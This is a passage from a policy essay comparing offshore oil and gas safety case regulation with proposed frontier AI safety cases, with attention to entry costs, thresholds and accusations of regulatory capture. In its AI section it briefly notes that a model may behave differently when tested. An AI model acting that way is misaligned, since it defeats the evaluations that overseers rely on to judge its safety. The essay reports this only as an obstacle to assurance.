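Companies' actions after the spill give some support to the view that fear of accidents motivated them. They jointly created the Marine Well Containment Company to provide equipment for stopping undersea blowouts. In March 2011 API approved a Center for Offshore Safety, open to every company that explored or produced in deep water. Companies that mainly wanted to weaken their competitors would have had less reason to share equipment and advice with them.

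However, an industry safety body could itself become a barrier to new competitors. Reilly suggested that such a body might expel companies that failed to follow best practice, and that the government might eventually make membership compulsory. Established companies would then have some power over who could operate, as Railtrack once did over train operators.

Reilly also urged oil and gas officials to support the government's request for $358 million to strengthen the offshore regulator, mostly by hiring staff. Lobbying records on that request would help test Steinzor's charge. A company that supported safety cases because regulators would check them only lightly should have opposed the money.

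## What makes the barrier higher or lower

In 1995, North Sea managers' most common fear was a return to detailed equipment rules, but a small newcomer might have welcomed them. If the government tells a company which valve to fit and how often to inspect it, two engineers can follow the rules without having to write an argument that the valve is good enough.

### Following a list or making an argument

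The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an American expert committee's study of high-hazard industries, sorts safety rules in two ways. A rule can require an action or a result, and it can address one cause of accidents or the danger as a whole.

| | Requires an action | Requires a result |
|---|---|---|
| One cause of accidents | Install a particular type of valve | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
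| The danger as a whole | Analyse the risks and run a safety management programme | Prevent releases of hazardous substances |

A safety case duty belongs with rules that require risk analysis and safety management. The National Academies point out that such rules are prescriptive in their own way, because they tell a company how to manage itself, though they let it choose its equipment. They warn that companies, especially smaller ones, may have to hire or train people to do the analysis and run the safety management system.

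A list of rules is cheap for a small company to follow because the regulator has already done the analysis. Suppose it costs £1 million to work out how to make a type of workboat safe. If the regulator does this once and 500 boats follow the resulting rules, the analysis costs £2,000 a boat. An owner who had to make their own safety argument would pay £100,000, even if they could do it for a tenth of the regulator's cost. But if there were only five such boats, the regulator's analysis would cost £200,000 a boat, and it would be cheaper for the owners to make their own arguments.

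Decker (2018) reviewed the research for the British government in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*. The review found it well established among economists that detailed rules tend to cost less where many firms often do the same thing, and that goal-based rules tend to cost less where activities are varied and rare. It also reports a concern that smaller firms under goal-based rules do too much or too little to comply, and that an industry of consultants develops to advise them.

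Detailed rules can also burden small firms, because the rules tend to multiply and a company may be unable to keep up with them all. Large firms can pay for advice on how to get around the rules, but small firms can't afford it. Decker found little research that tested these claims systematically, so most of them rest on reasoning rather than observation.

A newcomer with an unfamiliar technology is more likely to be held back by prescriptive rules than by a safety case requirement. Commercial ships mostly follow prescriptive rules, such as a requirement for guardrails at least 1,000 millimetres above the deck. Guardrails stop people falling overboard, so they serve no purpose on a vessel that never carries anyone. *Is Regulation really the barrier*, by Payne, Pearson and Stehr, compares these rules with the British navy's approach to autonomous ships. A commercial developer can ask for an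 exemption or show that its design is equally safe, but the existing procedures are meant for small departures from the rules, not for a ship that differs throughout. The developer must also work out which hazard each old rule was meant to control, so it ends up doing much of the work of a safety case through a process that wasn't designed for it.

The Ministry of Defence has used a risk-based approach to ship safety since 1996. Its ships still have to meet existing standards where these fit, and the developer argues from first principles about anything new. Payne and colleagues think commercial shipping could learn from this, but they expect the approach to need more experts, because specialists would have to work on every project rather than just writing technical standards for generalists to apply, as they do now. They also say little information about successful applications is public,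 so a newcomer can't easily see what a good one looks like.

All three are consultants who could gain from more demand for safety specialists, and they give no figures for the cost of either approach. Their account of how the work changes is still convincing because it explains why the same rule can be cheap to comply with for a conventional boat and nearly impossible for an unusual one.

A regulator can set a goal and also publish one or more methods that it will accept as meeting the goal, which lawyers call safe harbours. A small company with standard equipment can then use a published method, while a company with a new design can make its own argument. HSE already does something similar when it compares a company's measures with good practice. This works less well as the guidance grows, because a company may have to read so much that it might as well be following detailed rules.

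### What a detailed drilling rule cost small companies

A rule the United States adopted after the Deepwater Horizon accident is a prescriptive benchmark. It tightened the requirements for blowout preventers, well casing, cementing and other ways of keeping a well under control. BOEMRE's *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) compares the rule's estimated cost for large companies and for small ones (fewer than 500 employees).

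| | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 50 | About 90 |
| Estimated cost | $156 million | $27 million |
| Offshore revenue in 2009 | $27.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.57% | 0.66% |

A small company would pay 0.66 per cent of its revenue and a large one 0.57 per cent. A fixed cost per company would produce a much larger gap. The average small company in the table had revenue of about $46 million and the average large one $544 million, so a fixed cost of $1 million would take 2.2 per cent of the small company's revenue and 0.2 per cent of the large one's.

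However, BOEMRE seems to have mostly divided the cost by the number of wells, in which case its method could not have detected a cost that was fixed per company. It expected 90 per cent of the cost to fall on deepwater operations, where small companies drilled 12 per cent of the wells, and 10 per cent on shallow water, where they drilled 45 per cent. If the cost were the same for every well in a depth zone, small companies would pay 15.3 per cent of the total (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 45), which is close to the 14.8 per cent in BOEMRE's figures.

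Much of the cost of better well equipment probably depends on the number of wells, so the estimate is plausible. But it is a forecast of costs that most companies had not yet paid, and it doesn't include the effort a new company needs to learn the rules. We also have no comparable figure for safety cases as a share of revenue.

### How many companies entered the North Sea after 1992

If safety cases had closed the British North Sea to newcomers, we would expect few to have arrived since the duty began. In fact, a great many did. Hart Energy's *North Sea Squeeze*, an article from about 2006, gives figures from the consultancy Hannon Westwood. The number of companies holding licences had risen from 77 in 2001 to 143. In 2019 Westwood, an energy research firm, counted 170 new companies since 2008. The number with oil or gas reserves has since fallen sharply, according to Westwood's *The evolving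 corporate landscape on the UKCS*. (UKCS stands for the UK continental shelf.)

| Date | Companies with licences | Companies with reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 77 | No figure |
| About 2006 | 143 | 53 |
| 2014 | No figure | 74 |
| 2018 | No figure | 63 |
| 2026 | No figure | 34 |

The figure of 53 comes from adding up the groups of companies that Hannon Westwood listed as holding reserves, and later counts may define reserves differently.

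Licensing policy explains much of the growth up to 2006. The government offered large areas to small companies and made existing licence holders use their areas or risk losing them. Around 2003 it also introduced cheap "Promote" licences at £15 per square kilometre a year, which brought in 27 new companies, according to IJGlobal's *Over a barrel*. The end of routine safety case resubmission can't explain much of this growth, because it took effect only in April 2006.

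New oil fields were also getting smaller. Milhench, a Reuters journalist, reported that the average one held 248 million barrels of oil equivalent in the decade from 1966, but only 26 million from 2000 to 2008. British production peaked in 1999, according to Wood's *UKCS Maximising Recovery Review* (2014). Large companies lost interest in the smaller fields and sold them, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Independents working UKCS areas abandoned by majors* (2007) describes smaller producers taking their place.

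Many of the newcomers never needed their own safety case, because a company that only explores can hire a mobile rig, whose owner is responsible for its safety case. In about 2006, 87 of the 143 licence holders had no production. Westwood found that 94 of the 170 newcomers since 2008 were mainly explorers, many of them private start-ups. Together they had drilled only 8.8 net wells, where a quarter share in a well counts as a quarter of a well. Licence counts are therefore poor evidence that small companies could afford safety cases.

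Production is a better test. By 2019, 31 of the 170 newcomers held both reserves and production, and newcomers controlled 46 per cent of British output. They reached that share mainly by buying existing fields. They spent $29 billion on acquisitions but accounted for only 16 per cent of the reserves brought into production since 2008. We would expect this pattern if newcomers found it easier to take over an accepted safety case than to write one, but a buyer also gets a working platform and immediate income, which are better reasons to buy.

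Some newcomers were large. Those backed by private equity had spent $11 billion in total, and one of them, Chrysaor, held about 70 per cent of the group's reserves. Private companies' share of output rose from 8 per cent in 2010 to 30 per cent in 2020, according to OGV Energy's *The new North Sea players riding the wake of the retreating majors*. These companies include Ineos, a very large chemicals company.

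The later fall in the number of companies has little to do with safety cases. Westwood attributes it to the 2014 collapse in oil prices, political uncertainty, and taxes such as the Energy Profits Levy, an extra tax on oil and gas profits. Mergers also let companies make better use of tax losses. The six largest companies' share of reserves rose from 44 per cent in 2014 to 80 per cent in 2026.

New safety case regulations took effect in July 2015, early in this decline. HSE's 2020 review of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* estimated that changing to the new system cost companies about £130,000 per installation. This seems unlikely to have driven companies out of an industry where a single well could cost $16 million to drill. The review also found that 320 installations made the change, against a forecast of 386, and attributed the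 difference to the oil and gas market.

We can't tell from this evidence how many companies would have entered without the duty, because the counts begin in 2001 and miss the years just before and after it started, and there is no similar oil province without safety cases to compare with Britain. But the counts do rule out the strongest complaint, that newcomers can't get into production at all.

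HSE's review found that the 2015 regulations affected no small or micro businesses, so apparently no very small company was a duty holder. Safety cases might have kept such companies out, or the companies might have owned fields and paid someone else to be the duty holder.

### Hiring a company to hold the safety case

Under the 1992 regulations, a licence owner could appoint an operator that owned no share of the oil, and that operator became the duty holder. The oil services company Petrofac began offering to act as duty holder for clients in 1997. It runs the installation and takes responsibility for the safety case, while the client keeps the licence. In Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *Petrofac celebrates duty holder milestone* (2017), Petrofac says new companies buying fields from the majors often have few staff and usually need an experienced duty holder.

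A duty holder contract can make a sale much easier. When Faroe Petroleum bought two gas platforms, Schooner and Ketch, in 2014, Petrofac (2014) reported that it would continue to run them under such a contract, so Faroe did not have to build an organisation to operate them. Mulhall reports in *Petrofac evolves 'Duty Holder' model for North Sea* that another contract let Hibiscus and Ping take over the Anasuria group of fields on the day Petrofac became duty holder. Most of the offshore workers transferred to Petrofac, so the people who knew the equipment kept working on it.

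Suppose a management system and the specialists to run it cost a company with one platform £3 million a year. A contractor that runs 12 platforms might need a system that costs twice as much, but this would still be only £500,000 per platform. A newcomer that hires the contractor can share in the saving, but it still has to pay for the hazard analysis and physical changes that its own platform needs.

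The newcomer keeps more of the saving if contractors compete. If only one is available, it could charge almost £3 million for a service that costs it £500,000 to provide, leaving the newcomer barely better off. At least one other supplier exists, the engineering company Wood. Simmonite, a senior manager there, describes a similar service at two British gas terminals. Large companies also buy the service. In 2016, BP gave Petrofac a contract for an installation near the end of its life.

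A newcomer can't buy the safety case on its own, however. It comes as part of a service that covers operations, maintenance, engineering and emergency response. The Anasuria contract was worth about $250 million over five years and secured 65 jobs. That is about $770,000 a year per job, so it must have paid for much more than staff and documents. The owners replaced the fixed cost of an organisation with a fee, but the fee was large and they had committed to it for five years.

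Petrofac's figures suggest that the service has helped some new operators, but that most newcomers have entered without it. Its *Managed solutions* gives worldwide totals of nine new operators that the company helped to establish and 12 installations where it is now duty holder. Westwood counted 31 newcomers with reserves and production in Britain alone. Petrofac also says clients have cut operating costs by 20 to 30 per cent, but this is a sales claim, and some of the saving may come from running old platforms differently rather than from sharing safety specialists.

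Hiring a contractor doesn't remove the owner's responsibility. In 2004 officials were concerned that some operators lacked the resources to carry out their duties, according to CMS's *Proposed replacement of Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*. They proposed requiring licence owners to check that their operator was capable, supervise it, and take over its duties if HSE was not satisfied. CMS's *Proposed Changes to the Safety Case Regulations* warned that this liability would apply equally to every licence owner, even one with a tiny share. A small investor would therefore need to know enough about safety to judge its contractor.

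Under current law, the regulator must notify the licensing authority if an operator no longer has the capacity to operate safely, and the authority must end the operator's appointment. By 2020 this had happened once. Experienced contractors can also fail to meet safety requirements. In December 2019 Petrofac, the company responsible for wells at a drilling rig, received *Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019* (2019) because it had not put its policy for preventing major accidents into practice.

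### Why the safety benefit is hard to measure

Any change that makes entry cheaper may also make accidents more likely, so it matters how much the duty improves safety. The sociologist Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, explains that nobody can put a reliable figure on this because the disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare. The capsizing of the Norwegian rig Alexander Kielland in 1980 and the fire on Piper Alpha later that decade each killed more than 100 people in the North Sea, but there were no other accidents on that scale in the following 25 years.

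This looks like a great improvement, but it rests on only two events. If two disasters fell at random in a 33-year period, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that both would fall in the first eight years, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. Companies also learned from Piper Alpha and improved their technology, so even a real improvement might not be due to safety cases.

When the European Commission proposed safety cases for the whole European Union, it assumed that they would halve the cost of major accidents, because injuries and deaths had halved in Britain. Hopkins rejects this assumption because most injuries come from everyday hazards such as falls, and companies have had very low injury rates shortly before a disaster. Large leaks of oil and gas are a better indicator because they can lead directly to explosions. These leaks fell by at least half in Britain, which is a good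 reason to think the risk of major accidents fell, but we can't work out from this by how much.

The cost of an accident is almost as uncertain. The Commission counted damaged platforms, clean-up and compensation, but not the effect of a drilling ban or higher oil prices. It treated deaths as financially insignificant, since British officials valued a life at $2.4 million. Some risk analysts use a rule of thumb in which 100 deaths in one accident are 10,000 times as bad as a single death. At $10 million for one life, those 100 deaths would count as $100 billion instead of $1 billion. Hopkins doesn't recommend this calculation, but it shows how much the answer depends on how deaths are valued, which accident records can't settle.

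He argues that a safety case adds almost no cost for an American operator that already follows the rules on safety management systems properly, because it must analyse its hazards anyway. The extra expense falls on operators that would skimp if nobody checked. Operators would probably also have to pay for a larger regulator.

If he is right, the safety case itself adds less to the barrier than the full cost of hazard analysis, because a responsible newcomer would pay for most of that analysis under either system. But "negligible" is too optimistic for a company with no record, because persuading a regulator takes work even when the analysis is sound, as EDF found in its three-year argument over a reactor vent.

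### Exempting small companies or small hazards

A government that wants to help newcomers could exempt small companies from safety case requirements, or it could exempt installations that can't cause much harm. The two are easy to confuse because small companies often run small installations. If a safety case halved the yearly chance of a major accident from, say, 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, the value of that reduction would depend on how bad the accident would be.

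| | Cost of a major accident | Yearly benefit of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed oil platform | £5 billion | £500,000 |
| Simple gas platform with no crew | £100 million | £10,000 |

If a safety case costs £200,000 a year, it is worth having on the crewed platform but not on the simple gas platform, whoever owns them. An exemption for small companies would remove a worthwhile safety case from a small company's crewed platform and still require a large company to write a wasteful one for its simple gas platform.

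A small owner may even need the duty more. The National Academies note that bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, so having to pay for accidents deters it less. If the crewed platform's owner has only £50 million, it can't lose more than that in a £5 billion accident. Halving the risk is then worth £5,000 a year to the company and £500,000 to society as a whole. The company would not spend £200,000 on a safety case unless it had to. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers would want to examine the platform, and the newcomer would have to satisfy them instead of the regulator.

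If small companies are exempt, large firms also have a reason to put each platform into a separate small company. The law can prevent this by counting the whole group as one firm, but a genuine newcomer with outside investors may then have trouble proving that it is independent.

Before a regulator can exempt low-hazard installations, someone has to assess the hazard. For familiar equipment, the regulator can use a simple test, such as whether people live on the platform or how much gas it holds. With a new technology, finding out whether the hazard is small may require much of the analysis that the exemption was supposed to avoid. Varying the depth of the safety case may be more practical than waiving it. HSE already spends much less time assessing simple installations, without any formal exemption.

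### Reusing evidence, cutting fees and drafting with AI

Reusing evidence that a regulator has already accepted can save a newcomer far more than a fee reduction, but one company has to produce that evidence first. Suppose ten companies need the same £2 million analysis. If the other nine can use it free once one has paid for it, each has a reason to wait. Letting the first company charge the others £200,000 each would remove that reason, because it would recover £1.8 million and pay the same as everyone else. A regulator that publishes accepted safety cases without any such charge would help later companies but might discourage the first.

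Reuse also repeats mistakes. New Zealand's goal-based building rules let builders widely adopt cheap new methods when little was known about how they would last, which led to the leaky buildings affair that Decker describes. If ten platforms share one analysis with a wrong assumption about a valve, all ten have the same weakness. The regulator can reduce this risk by examining a shared analysis more thoroughly than a single company's and still requiring each company to assess its own location, crew and design changes.

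Fee relief is simpler but usually saves little. During the change to the 2015 regulations, the regulator charged about £8,100 per installation, on top of the £130,000 that companies spent. Waiving the fee would have cut the total by 6 per cent. It would matter more to a small drone operator, whose authorisation can cost more than half as much as a drone. Taxpayers or other companies would have to make up the money, or the regulator would have to manage with fewer staff. The last option could hurt newcomers most, since fewer inspectors mean longer waits.

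Lower entry costs don't guarantee that new companies will be useful either. After reviewing the record of the exploration start-ups, Westwood questioned whether Britain should have encouraged so many private companies with little capital to take licences. Those companies received concessions on licences, not on safety fees, but any company that enters only because of a discount may lack the money to drill a well or repair a platform.

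AI could reduce the cost of drafting safety cases. This might help newcomers most, because an established company can already copy from its earlier ones. The saving is limited where most of the money goes on equipment. In the Aberdeen survey, halving the cost of documents would have cut total spending by only 7 per cent. The saving could be greater in a project where documents are a larger share of the cost, but to measure it we would have to count the hours that engineers spend checking the draft and the regulator spends reading it, as well as the time saved in writing it.

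If drafting becomes cheaper, safety cases could easily get longer. Companies told HSE in its 2020 review that theirs had already become so large and repetitive under the 2015 regulations that they were losing effectiveness and were of little use to the workforce. HSE charges by the hour, so a newcomer that submits 800 pages when 300 would do could lose part of its drafting savings to extra fees.

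## Would safety cases for AI protect the leading developers?

A company new to the North Sea can hire a contractor to hold its safety case, and that contractor may already run a dozen platforms. A new AI company could not hire anyone with comparable experience, because no American or European law yet requires a developer to get a safety case accepted before releasing a model. But researchers have worked out what an AI safety case might contain in enough detail to show where the costs would fall.

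### What a developer would have to argue

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models at least as capable as the best available. The developer would describe the model and who could use it, state a safety objective, and argue from evidence that the model meets it. The objective might be to keep the yearly chance that the model will cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million.

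For a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the argument could go like this:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It asks experts how capable a model would have to be to cause each kind of harm.
3. It tests the model, and outsiders try to make it do dangerous things.
4. It estimates how much users could improve the model after release.
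5. It argues that the model would remain below every danger level even with those improvements.

A more capable model would fail the last step, so its developer would need a different argument. The developer might argue that safeguards stop the model from causing harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause harm, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues say there are not yet well-established methods for supporting these arguments. One difficulty is that a model may behave differently when tested.

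The developer of the strongest model might therefore have to do original research before it could write an acceptable safety case. Followers could skip this research if the leader published its methods, but would have to repeat it if the leader kept them secret.

### Why frequent releases make the cost recur

A North Sea safety case can last for the life of the platform, with a full review every five years. An AI safety case would go out of date much sooner. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for extra training that uses up to 10 per cent as much computing as the original training. The developer must prepare a new case if either limit is exceeded. A newly discovered way around the model's safeguards could also force an update.

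Suppose a safety case costs $5 million for each new model and $1 million for each update. A developer that releases two models and makes four updates a year would pay $14 million. That is 0.14 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, and 7 per cent for one with revenue of $200 million.

### When safety cases suit AI

Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases to specific rules, and judge how well each one fits AI:

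| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Experts can't say exactly which precautions would be enough, and rules are slow to change | Likely |
| Developers know much more than the regulator | Likely |
| The activity is very risky | Possible |
| The duty covers few developers | Likely for now, but it may not last |
| Those developers can absorb the cost | Likely, because only well-funded companies can build such models |

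The last two conditions make safety cases affordable for existing developers, but they don't establish whether another company could enter the market. Critics could accept both conditions and still worry about a market with only a handful of rich companies.

Buhl and colleagues divide the extra cost of safety cases into risk management and documentation. A developer that already manages its risks well would pay mainly for documentation. By 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing dangerous capabilities, and four had done so. These companies would have less left to pay for than a newcomer, which would have to pay for both risk management and documentation. Templates and shared guidance would reduce the documentation cost for everyone.

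Followers could also benefit if regulators adopted a proposal to replace safety cases with precise rules as the technology advances. Suppose a leader spends $5 million to show that certain tests and safeguards are adequate. If the regulator turns these into a rule, a company that reaches the same level of capability a year later might spend only $500,000 following it. The leader would have paid for most of the analysis, much as the first buyer of a reactor design pays for a review that later buyers can use. The rule would not help a newcomer whose model is more capable than the leader's in this way.

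*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar progression from broad principles to detailed rules. This advice assumes that frontier developers can cope with not knowing exactly what the regulator wants. If they can't, the paper says, a more rules-heavy approach might be better. The assumption is more likely to be wrong for a newcomer than for a company with a large legal department.

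### Subsidies for small and new developers

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter system based on how American regulators certify aircraft. Any developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing would need permission before training a model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and experiments to test them. The developer could release the model only after it had passed.

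This would require a new company to seek approval both before and after training, its largest expense. A delay after training would be especially costly, because new models overtake the leading ones every year. If a developer can charge a good price for a model for 12 months before rivals surpass it, a three-month review takes away a quarter of that time. An established developer could keep selling its previous model during the review. *Certified Safe* also notes that regulators may approve familiar companies faster.

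The paper calls the burden on entrants a "shallow challenge", meaning one that is easy to solve. It proposes that the regulator give small and new companies more help and subsidise them, perhaps from fees that developers pay. Suppose five leading developers pay $12 million each in fees and the regulator spends a quarter of the total on subsidies. It could give five newcomers $3 million each, leaving each to pay $2 million of a $5 million safety case.

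The extra help may be harder to provide than the money. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with about 9 per cent of all people with doctorates. It predicts that the regulator can manage with a small staff because few companies can afford to train frontier models. If the subsidies attracted newcomers, the same staff would have more applications to review, and every applicant might wait longer.

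Governments have adopted neither proposal. American states have mostly required developers to publish their plans and report accidents, and federal bills have focused on outside evaluation.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and review them every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains that a developer must also publish a report, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, before it releases or modifies a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but adds a registration scheme and lets regulators write more detailed rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

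| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on a similar test | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act as adopted presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model | Much the same, plus registration | Test models, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
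| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to the public | Within 72 hours | To the EU's AI Office |
| Must a regulator accept a safety case before release? | No | No | No |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to a safety case. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a report on each high-risk model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Like an oil company, the developer has to make an argument, but it doesn't have to wait for the office to agree. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had that month gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer, so a developer with a weak argument still takes a risk.

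An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Even under that ban, developers would have judged their own models before release.

SB 53 could also help newcomers. It set up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, according to the California Legislature. Cheaper computing could be worth far more to a small developer than any saving on paperwork.

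### How thresholds treat small firms

California's revenue test spares young companies from the heaviest duties, even if their models are very large. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the test includes affiliates' revenue and uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million has some time to prepare.

Suppose a developer expects its revenue to rise from $480 million to $520 million, and would keep $12 million of the increase as profit. It should still expand if the extra duties cost $3 million a year, but if they cost $20 million, it would do better to stay below the threshold unless it expected to grow well beyond it. Fast-growing AI companies probably expect to, so the threshold is more likely to discourage a company that has found a profitable niche.

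California's revenue test does not measure danger, since a well-funded company with no sales can train the same model as a company with billions in revenue. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was worth $24 billion by May 2024. Such a company can afford safety work even when it earns too little to have the state's fullest duties. The EU's systemic risk rules have no revenue test, so they could apply to such a company from its first large model.

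A developer just above a computing threshold can easily avoid it. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ could cut the run by about a tenth and accept a slightly weaker model, while a company planning to use three times the threshold would have to cut its run by two-thirds.

The effect of a fixed computing threshold also changes as technology improves. *Certified Safe* projects that the cost of matching the capabilities of a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. It warns that the regulator could then have to deal with many more companies. But most of that fall comes from better methods that need less computing. At the rates it cites, the price of computing falls by a factor of four over those four years, while better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of 64. A run of 10²⁶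 operations would still cost about $38 million in 2028. The $1 million model would use far fewer operations and so fall below the threshold.

The regulator would then have to choose between missing cheap but dangerous models and lowering the threshold. If it lowered the threshold, a $5 million safety case that once added 3 per cent to the cost of training would cost five times as much as the training itself. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also warns in Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* that measuring computing power could catch harmless models and overlook smaller ones that pose real risks.

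### Compliance costs beside training costs

We lack a published estimate of what a full AI safety case would cost. The nearest official figure is for privacy risk assessments, which are much simpler. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* reports that California's economists expected each business to spend 120 hours in the first year meeting new requirements for these assessments. At $56.40 an hour, that comes to $6,768 per business.

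The hourly rate is a simple average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. It includes no engineers, although an AI safety case would need many of them. Another version of the study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and argues that official figures are too low, because chatbots playing the part of compliance officers gave much higher numbers. Official estimates may well be too low, but the chatbots' numbers are guesses rather than records of what companies spent.

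*Certified Safe* reported that the leading models of 2024 cost more than $100 million to train, and that a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if past trends continued. The table compares this with a model that costs $20 million. Apart from the privacy figure, the compliance costs are invented. The middle one is based on 12,000 hours at $200 an hour, and the highest on 100 specialists at $500,000 each.

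| Compliance cost | Share of a $1 billion training cost | Share of a $20 million training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $6,768 | Under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| $2.4 million | 0.24% | 12% |
| $50 million | 5% | 250% |

A $50 million safety case would add only 5 per cent to the cost of the larger model. In the standard economic model of market entry, a 5 per cent increase in fixed costs reduces the number of firms by only 2 or 3 per cent. The same safety case would make the smaller model too expensive to develop. The danger to competition therefore depends more on whether the law covers cheap models than on whether safety cases are expensive for the leading developers.

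### The accusation of regulatory capture

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, started the main public argument about who would benefit. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes SB 1047 as an attempt to regulate the largest and most powerful models. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the final version of the bill would have required its developer to write safety protocols and hire outside auditors every year.

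The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill, as did many start-ups. They argued that it would expose developers to too much legal risk and discourage them from releasing models that others could build on. The investors had money at stake because they own shares in companies that develop or use AI models. The $100 million threshold would have exempted almost all start-ups from the bill's duties, so the stronger objection was that start-ups might lose access to free models.

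OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The opposition of three of the largest developers is good evidence that the leaders, as a group, did not see it as protection from competitors.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies.

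Amodei's reply addresses only part of the accusation. Anthropic benefits from start-ups that pay to use its models, but a start-up that trains a competing model threatens it. Anthropic's support for the exemption is better evidence against the accusation, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have had reason to oppose the exemption. But the exemption doesn't protect a rival with revenue just above $500 million.

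Some conservatives remain unconvinced by Dario Amodei's proposals for regulating AI. In the National Review commentary *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) says Amodei wants the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company, and reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" elsewhere.

OpenAI has its own political interests. It says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given no money to super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws. OpenAI says employees who make such donations speak only for themselves.

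### Anthropic's draft bill

Safety groups make the opposite charge, that AI companies want rules that are too weak. Their best evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published the draft in October 2026.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The government would have to persuade a federal court that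 the model was this dangerous, whereas an oil company must convince its regulator that its platform is safe enough.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. Both bills would require outside evaluation and override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but only the FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

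Hashim thought the draft looked like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a dangerous model. Encode helped to sponsor SB 1047 and SB 53, so the draft would have undone some of Encode's work. Safety groups also have more influence when politicians take AI risks seriously, and organisations that promote auditing would gain from a law that required it.

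Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the bill after the criticism. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when people circulate a bill, others understand it to be what they are asking for.

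The draft doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking models would help a small developer at least as much as a large one. A simpler explanation for the draft is that Anthropic would benefit from a single national law that limited the government's power over its models. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

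Sacks and the safety groups could each be right about some of Anthropic's proposals. Any company would like rules that cost it little and its rivals a lot, but this draft imposed low costs on Anthropic without imposing high costs on its rivals.

### What the leaders proposed next

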